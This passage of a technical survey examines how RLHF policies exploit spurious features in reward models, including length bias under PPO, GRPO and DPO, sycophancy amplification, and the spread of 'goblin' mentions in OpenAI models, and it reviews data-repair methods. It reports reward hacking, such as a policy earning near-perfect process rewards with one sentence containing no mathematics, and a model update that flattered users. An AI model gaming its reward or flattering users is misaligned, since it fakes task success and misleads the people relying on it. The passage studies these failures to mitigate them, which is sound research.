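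They also trained a policy on a small reward model designed to pick up length and little else. Its answers were about as long as those from ordinary PPO, but a separate reward model scored them below the starting policy's answers, while it scored ordinary PPO's answers above the starting policy's. This suggests that ordinary PPO had learned something besides length. The two studies used different data and judges, so how much a learned reward adds beyond length probably varies from case to case.

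### Newer reward models under GRPO

Training against better reward models can still make answers longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models against a Skywork reward model from 2025. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests, the larger model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 while its average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The smaller model's score on AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, fell from 40.1 to 33.9 although its answers became 2.7 times as long. A run with a length-adjusted reward scored higher and avoided most of the extra length.

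Tests of the reward model alone might not have predicted this. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, a Llama-based Skywork model of the same size was biased against verbose solutions. Chat requests differ from mathematics problems, and a policy in training can produce responses with lengths and styles that a fixed test does not contain.

GRPO can also magnify a small bias. It subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four equally good answers have 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens, and the reward model adds 0.405 points per 100 tokens. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A bonus of only 0.0405 points per 100 tokens would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. The length bonus matters most on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good, because large differences in quality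 would dominate the standard deviation.

*Cliff* (2026) analyses the pressure on length when GRPO rewards only correct answers. If every token counts equally, this pressure is the sum of each answer's advantage times its length. The advantages sum to zero, so the pressure is positive exactly when correct answers are longer on average than incorrect ones. The paper therefore concludes that a policy cannot exploit length under such a reward. With a learned reward, the same sum is positive whenever longer answers score higher within a group, and a length bonus can cause that even if length is unrelated to correctness.

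Length can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward. The usual GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a long answer counts for less. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this weakens the push away from long wrong answers and strengthens the push towards short correct ones. A policy that is usually wrong then drifts towards longer answers, and one that is usually right drifts towards shorter ones. According to the paper, the effect is minor in GRPO but pronounced in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. A change in length during training is therefore a reason to examine the reward model, but not proof that it is biased.

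Style can become a larger problem during training than a test of the reward model suggests. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They found that rewording solutions or changing their verbosity usually moved the scores of two such models by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used GRPO to train a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. With a Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

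To find out what had earned the reward, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the starting policy and 0.641 for the trained policy, but only 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Wording therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rewording but can hardly have come from better mathematics, given the low accuracy. The training run used a smaller Skywork model than the rewording tests did, so the difference in size may explain part of the contrast. Under a Qwen process reward model that identifies the first wrong step, the policy learned to write just one sentence, promising to solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mathematics, and so no mistakes, and received a nearly perfect reward.

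The same problem has occurred in large training runs. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly with a generative reward model, which is a language model used as a judge. Its developers varied the training data, added adversarial examples and changed the judge's architecture, but these measures often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. They therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy began to gain reward just by writing longer answers.

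### When training amplifies sycophancy

Whether optimisation increases a behaviour depends on how the reward model scores the answers that show it. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for the change under the KL-regularised objective. For agreement with a user's false claim, it is

rise in agreement = Cov( agreement, exp(r / β) ) / Z.

The covariance is over the reference policy's answers to a prompt, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. When optimisation is weak, this is approximately

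p · (1 − p) · gap / β,

where p is the share of answers that agree and the gap is how much higher they score on average. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers agree with a false claim, and each scores 0.3 points higher than each answer that corrects it. The share of agreeing answers then rises to 25% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 0.1. If the reference policy never agrees, the share stays at zero. Under strong optimisation the average gap can mislead, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones.

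The gap comes from comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, the gap is positive when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. This average can be negative even when annotators choose the agreeing answer most of the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy.

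Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in public reward models by adding a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. They then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The policy was also more sycophantic over the whole set after PPO than before. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so the theory can explain this overall increase only if the rises on the minority of questions outweighed the falls on the rest. The PPO comparison did not separate the two groups, so it is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the best-of-N results.

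OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal. If users rated agreeable answers more highly, this fits the pattern of training moving towards what the score favours.

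Sycophancy also arises outside preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training and then to 93.5% during later reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

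Other measurements of the same model lead to a different conclusion. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the preference stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of such disagreements by separating two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. The first is shifting an answer towards a claim in the prompt. Even models without instruction training did this, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The second is abandoning an answer because the user objected, which was largely absent from these models but present in every model with further training.

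Yao and colleagues also point out that how often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly a claim influences it and how firmly it held its original answer. Training can make a model hold its answers more firmly without reducing the claim's influence, so two studies can report opposite trends in the same model. The open models in these comparisons were trained on preferences with DPO or related methods, not PPO. Their results show that a policy can learn sycophancy without a reward model, but they do not measure how much sycophancy PPO adds when the reward model favours agreement.

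### The spread of goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) described a spurious feature that had spread through several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality with a playful style. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as the others.

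The instructions for the personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. To look for a further cause, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The words may have accompanied the playful style that the reward was meant to encourage, but they were not that style.

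A KL penalty does little to prevent such a habit, because changing one word changes few of the policy's probabilities. Suppose a policy mentions goblins in one out of 10,000 responses, and training raises this to one in 100. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.04 nats. At β = 0.1, a bonus of about 0.46 points for each response with a goblin would make this increase optimal.

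The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions during training, although the reward applied only with them. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an update for one can change the other. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the habit more likely in the next model. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

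OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

The OpenAI case documents a reward that favoured an irrelevant word, a policy that used the word more often and later training data that contained the resulting text. It cannot show how PPO in particular behaves with a Bradley–Terry reward model, because OpenAI does not specify the reinforcement learning algorithm or the form of the reward signal. The reward may have come from a model trained on preference pairs, a language model acting as judge or something else.

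## DPO: spurious features without a separate reward model

DPO can learn the same kinds of errors that best-of-N sampling and PPO exploit, because it fits a reward to the same preference pairs as an ordinary reward model does. It stores that reward in the policy's own probabilities, and has no stage in which an algorithm searches for answers that a separate network scores highly.

### From the optimal policy to the implicit reward

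Let π* be the solution of the KL-regularised objective, the policy proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this expression into the objective shows why π* is the solution. For any policy π,

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

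The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

The rearranged formula also implies that any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward, which is β times its log-ratio to the reference policy. Computing Z(x) would be impractical because it is a sum over every possible response, but it cancels in the DPO loss.

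In the running example, the two answers in each pair differ by 100 tokens and the longer one wins 60% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, the same margin that the ordinary reward model learned. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios must then differ by 4.05, so the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's is about 58 times what it was under the reference policy. If the log-ratio is linear in length and lengths have the same spread as in the PPO example, the average answer grows by 405 tokens at a KL divergence of 8.2 nats. Idealised reinforcement learning against the length reward ends at the same point. Omitting the reward model therefore does not remove the bias, because the mean bias and correlation leakage that Moya and colleagues describe come from the pairs, and DPO trains on the same pairs.

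### What the preference pairs leave open

This agreement depends on the assumption that the log-ratio is linear in length. The pairs constrain only the responses that someone compared. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate this with three possible responses and two comparisons that rank the first two responses in opposite orders. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does so too. The trained policy can therefore minimize the loss by splitting its answers evenly between them or by almost always giving the third response, which nobody has judged.

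In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that every optimal PPO policy for a reward model fitted to the preference data also minimises the DPO loss, and they use a similar example to show that the reverse is false. The reference policy gives the first two of three responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contain one pair, which prefers the first response to the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, because it never gives the second. PPO could not produce this policy, since its KL penalty would be infinite.

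The reverse fails here only because the reference policy gives the third response zero probability. A language model gives every response some probability. When the reference policy is a language model, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the KL-regularised optimum for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well, so in principle the two methods share the same set of solutions. Training can still tend to find different solutions with each method.

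PPO scores the policy's new responses during training and applies a KL penalty to them. Standard DPO applies its loss only to the stored preference pairs, and the policy's probabilities for all other responses change as a side effect. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that both DPO and a learned reward model overvalued some responses missing from the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of these responses low.

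### Length in DPO-trained policies

The first detailed study of length in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), found that a small length imbalance in the preference data led policies to write much longer answers. The experiments used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller values of β led to longer answers.

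Park and colleagues then found that, at β = 0.1, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data. But length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers written by the trained policies, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. Checking only the preference data would not have revealed this pattern.

Part of the contrast arises because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, which is a sum with one term per token. On the policy's own answers, these terms are positive on average because their average is a KL divergence between two next-token distributions. If the average term is 0.1 nats, a 50-token answer has a log-ratio of about 5 and a 200-token answer about 20, even if training has not made long answers more common. The regression can therefore overstate the policy's preference for length. The doubling in length is better evidence because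 it does not depend on this calculation.

Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on the three datasets from their PPO study and also found longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Accuracy of the ordinary reward model | 62% | 70% | 80% |
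| Accuracy of DPO's implicit reward | 57% | 62% | 78% |
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

DPO lengthened answers less than PPO on all three datasets. The comparison does not hold KL divergence fixed, so this may reflect weaker optimisation rather than a smaller length bias. On WebGPT and Stack, the implicit reward was only one or two points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response, though this does not show that it relied on length.

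Park and colleagues also derived a correction. They subtract α points per token from the reward in the KL-regularised objective and repeat the derivation, which gives

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) ),

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. In the running example, α = 0.00405 makes the added term account for the whole margin of 0.405. The implicit rewards of the two answers no longer need to differ, and the policy keeps the reference policy's lengths.

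In their dialogue experiment, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its GPT-4-judged win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The corrected version improved steadily over two passes. It ended with a higher win rate than standard DPO, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. This suggests that standard DPO learned length first and made little progress on harder features afterwards.

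Removing the length effect does not prevent overoptimisation, however. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They compared DPO with IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against those in the dataset. Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, although the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. With a weak KL constraint, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data. Adding Park and colleagues' length term did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

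Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Their formula for best-of-N, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the log-ratio was explained by length on the policies' own answers. Length explained more for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and more for policies that had stayed close to the reference policy. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. The per-token effect described above applies to this measurement too, but the hypothesis fits the early growth in length that Park and colleagues saw. If they are right, a larger β would reduce the extra length but make length a larger share of what the policy learns.

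### Implicit and explicit reward models on unfamiliar responses

An implicit reward can rank pairs of responses just as an ordinary, explicit reward model does, so researchers can train both on the same data and compare them. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with three language models and three preference datasets in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

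Lin and colleagues varied prompts and responses separately to find out which change caused the gap. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the same kind of prompts and had a newer language model write the answers. The implicit model did worse in both tests. Responses also change during DPO, as the policy moves away from the answers in its training data.

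*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap between explicit and implicit reward models to the implicit model's dependence on individual tokens. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal state at the end of the response. Training on a pair raises the scores of new responses whose internal state is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. These states reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of a good answer tends to rise too. The implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, and raising the probability of one token leaves less for the alternatives. If the chosen answer begins with "Yes", training may make "Certainly" less likely as the first word and so lower the reward of an equally good answer that begins with it.

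They tested this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four fixed wordings of agreement, and the rejected ones were four fixed wordings of disagreement. Both types of reward model ranked these wordings perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the rewards of paraphrases in the wrong direction.

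In more realistic tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the results depended on what had changed.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
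| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models handled new wording better, while the implicit ones did as well or better on new subjects. The implicit models also did better on the mathematics and code test, but part of that test consists of mathematics pairs from the other benchmark, RewardBench. Results on those pairs should be interpreted with caution because of the difference in answer format that *reWordBench* pointed out.

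These results only partly agree with those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap between implicit and explicit reward models on familiar data, but an advantage for explicit ones on nearly all other datasets. Their datasets all contained chat, question answering or summaries, so changes in wording may have mattered more than changes in subject. Differences in training settings could also contribute to the disagreement.

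Razin and colleagues reject another explanation, that an implicit reward model must be able to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, although its language model never produced a correct route.

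Ranking accuracy does not show which training method gives better answers. Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue and programming tasks, and PPO did better in every experiment. They found that DPO does worse when the preference data differ from the policy's own outputs, and that reducing this mismatch improves it. PPO's results depended on several details, including large batches and a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one, so PPO without them might not have the same advantage.

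### Spurious patterns planted in the training data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the chosen answers, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from answers labelled as good or bad without needing pairs. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on datasets in which 10% or 90% of the examples followed a known spurious pattern, then tested them on a wider range of questions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent at each level.

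| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
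| Documents: the answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: every chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: correct responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning in mathematics but worse in most of the document tests. The exception was the dataset full of "no answer" responses, where supervised fine-tuning collapsed at the 90% level but DPO lost only 2.5 points. On two other instruction tasks, all the methods scored close to zero in most cases.

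Shuieh and colleagues suggest that preference-based methods may overemphasise surface cues in document-based tasks. Their results give this little support, because DPO's accuracy on those tasks was already low with 10% spurious data and hardly changed with 90%. Across all the tasks, it never fell by more than 3 points. This stability may be due to lighter training rather than resistance to spurious features. DPO made one pass over the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three with a learning rate almost seven times as high, so the DPO models may have changed less. Comparing each trained model with its starting point would help to separate these explanations.

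### When a flawed reward model labels the pairs

When a reward model labels pairs for DPO, it marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen even if the gap is small, which can magnify a small bias. In the running example, it marks the longer answer as chosen every time, instead of 60% of the time. With these labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows, so no finite amount of extra length is optimal, and answers can keep getting longer as long as training continues. Sampling the labels instead, so that the longer answer is chosen with the reward model's own probability of 60%, would restore the optimum of 405 extra tokens. When answers also differ in quality, a small length bonus decides the label only if their quality is nearly equal.

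The reward model may also become less accurate as the policy changes. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured this on four tasks with a known true reward. One task was to use as many different nouns as possible in 50 tokens. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and kept it fixed while it labelled new answers from the policy for DPO. Its accuracy on the current policy's answers generally declined during training, and at some points was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

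Fresh labels still helped. The table gives the final true reward for three methods that started with the same comparisons. Higher is better, and scores can't be compared between tasks.

| Task | DPO on the original pairs | PPO with the fixed reward model | DPO on fresh pairs labelled by the fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using different nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Including common words | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
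| Writing text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Solving arithmetic expressions step by step | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

DPO with fresh labels did best on every task, although the labels became less reliable. The policies were small, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The tasks were also simple, so it is unclear how large the benefit would be in ordinary conversation.

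Singhal and colleagues' own method, D2PO, periodically obtains true labels for some of the current policy's answers and uses them to update the reward model, which then labels many more answers. The updated model's accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes improved. The fixed model's decline therefore cannot be due only to answers becoming more alike and harder to rank as the policy improves, which could lower accuracy even without a change in distribution. Updating helped less in a more realistic test, where a strong public reward model supplied the true labels.

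A developer could also do without a separate reward model by using the policy's implicit reward to label its own answers. In the D2PO experiments, this failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the common-words task, though it did best on the remaining task. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the policy's labelling errors fed back into its training. Lin and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare labels from an explicit reward model with labels from the implicit reward of an earlier DPO policy. Ordinary DPO raised the Gemma model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit ones.

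## Repairing the training data

Developers can reduce the weight that a reward model or DPO gives to a spurious feature by adding preference pairs in which the feature does not predict the winner. In the running example, the two answers differ by 100 tokens and the longer one wins 60 out of 100 comparisons, which gives length a weight of 0.405.

Suppose a developer adds 100 ties with the same gap and picks each winner at random. The longer answer then wins 55% of all comparisons, and the weight falls to 0.20. Ties with a gap of 300 tokens would reduce it to 0.04, because the same weight produces a larger margin, and so a larger loss, on each of them. Instead of picking winners at random, some methods give each tie the loss

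−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This is the average loss over the two possible winners, and it is lowest when the scores are equal.

A developer could also add pairs in which the shorter answer wins. Twenty of these would bring the weight to zero, so they work faster than ties. But 40 would make it −0.29, and the reward model would penalise length. Ties in this example can shrink the weight but never reverse it. Overshooting is also a risk in practice, since Fein and colleagues attributed the bias against long solutions in newer reward models to data that developers had selected to remove the opposite bias.

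### Responses from other prompts

*RRM* (short for "robust reward model"; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes new training pairs from existing responses. For each prompt, it combines the chosen and rejected responses with those from two other prompts picked at random. These six responses form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one response answers the prompt, and it is labeled the winner even if annotators originally rejected it. In the remaining six, neither response answers the prompt, so the pair is labeled a tie.

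Moving a response to another prompt makes it useless as an answer but leaves its length, bold text and stock phrases unchanged. A long chosen response therefore wins on its own prompt and loses or ties on others. If chosen responses are 0.2 units longer on average, the length differences cancel out across the 14 new pairs, and the average difference across all 15 pairs is only 0.013. Because the original pairs stay in the data, the causal effect of such features on the preference label becomes much weaker but doesn't disappear, although Liu and colleagues state that the new pairs eliminate it.

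RRM doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, but it can only balance features that a response keeps when it is paired with another prompt. A sycophantic response no longer matches the user's views when it is paired with someone else's question, so RRM probably does little about sycophancy.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so they scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million pairs in total. They built pairwise reward models on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9b-it. Pairwise models read two responses together and predict which is preferred, instead of scoring each one separately.

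RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat pairs but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The table shows how the resulting policies did against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The adjusted win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

| Method | Reward model | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
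|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO on labels from the reward model | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO on labels from the reward model | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The plain win rate rose by only 2 to 5 points, while the adjusted win rate rose by 11 to 22. RRM therefore helped mainly by shortening the policies' answers to 58% to 71% of their previous length, with similar or slightly better quality. Leaving out the ties hardly changed the DPO result, so most of the benefit came from pairs in which one response answered the prompt and the other did not.

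Liu and colleagues also planted a known artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. When they then added the phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N sampling, RRM selected those responses less often than the ordinary reward model. A fixed phrase is a favourable case for RRM, because it means the same under every prompt.

### Edited responses

RRM's new pairs mostly teach a reward model to judge whether a response fits the question, which is only part of quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs that also differ in how good the answer is. In its method, Crome, a language model first lists the core attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to be better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible, and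 Crome labels the better version as preferred. Crome also creates ties by attaching pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question. As in RRM, it then keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

The ties counteract side effects of the rewriting. A clearer version of a response is often longer, so training on the rewritten pair alone would teach the reward model to favor length somewhat. The same two responses are labeled a tie when paired with an unrelated question, even though one is still longer. A reward model that rewards length will get the tie wrong, but one that rewards clear answers to the question can fit both labels.

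Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new responses and compared the methods on RewardBench.

| Base model | Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bradley–Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley–Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
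| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley–Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

The largest gains over RRM were mostly in safety, where accuracy with the first model in the table rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. On difficult chat pairs, RRM was better in three of the six comparisons.

Crome also did best on 21 of 23 transformations in a reconstruction of *reWordBench*, although it already had much of this lead on the original pairs. The accuracy of Crome's pairwise model fell by 19.8% between the original and altered pairs, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

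Part of the improvement may come from what Gemini has learned about good answers. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the examples instead of Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise the remaining lead and suggest that the method does more than pass on what the writing model has learned.

For best-of-N, GPT-4 compared the responses that different reward models selected for 2,985 prompts. At N = 4, Crome's choice won 28.1% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's choice and lost 13.9%, and the rest were ties. At N = 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons at every N, and its lead grew with N because ties became rarer, probably because two reward models more often pick the same response from four candidates than from 32. The figures therefore don't show that Crome helps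 more under stronger selection. The results against RRM were almost identical, with 45.5% won and 22.0% lost at N = 32.

Ties mattered more here than in RRM. Adding any of the kinds of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried worked better than training on the rewritten pairs alone. Ties between responses placed under unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, and ties made by rewriting the worse response to match the content of the better one did best on *reWordBench*.

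Developers who already know that length is the problem can edit length directly. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) make some counterfactuals by changing a response's length while keeping its meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. They make others by worsening the content at the same length, for example by replacing correct information. An automatic classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same.

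Suppose the reward model prefers a 400-token response A to a 300-token response B. Kim and colleagues repeat the comparison with several versions of A and B that have the same content but different lengths. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they count the pair as length-biased and add two new pairs, one in which B beats a 300-token version of A and one in which A beats an equally long version of itself with worse content. They report that this reduced length bias in the reward model and made the policy's answers more concise.

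The new label for A and B comes from the reward model's preference at equal length, and no person checks it. Kim and colleagues assume that this preference reflects content. That assumption fails if the reward model prefers B for its bold text, or if shortening A removed a useful step. The added pair would then have a wrong label where the human label was correct.

### Giving misleading pairs less weight

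Developers can also reduce the influence of misleading pairs without adding new ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to make versions of each chosen response with different formatting, wording or tone. During training, they check how much these superficial changes affect the current reward model. A pair's sensitivity s is the average change in its margin, plus a penalty for each version that reverses the preference. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

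max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing the formatting changes the margin by 0.4 without reversing the preference, the pair counts for 60% of its usual weight. A change of 0.9 or more reduces the weight to 10%. The method uses the altered responses only to measure sensitivity, not as training pairs.

DynaCF raised the RM-Bench accuracy of reward models based on Qwen3 from 69.0% to 73.1% at four billion parameters and from 72.2% to 74.2% at eight billion. Most of the gain came from the hard pairs, where superficial features are a poor guide. The smaller model's accuracy on these pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while its accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed.

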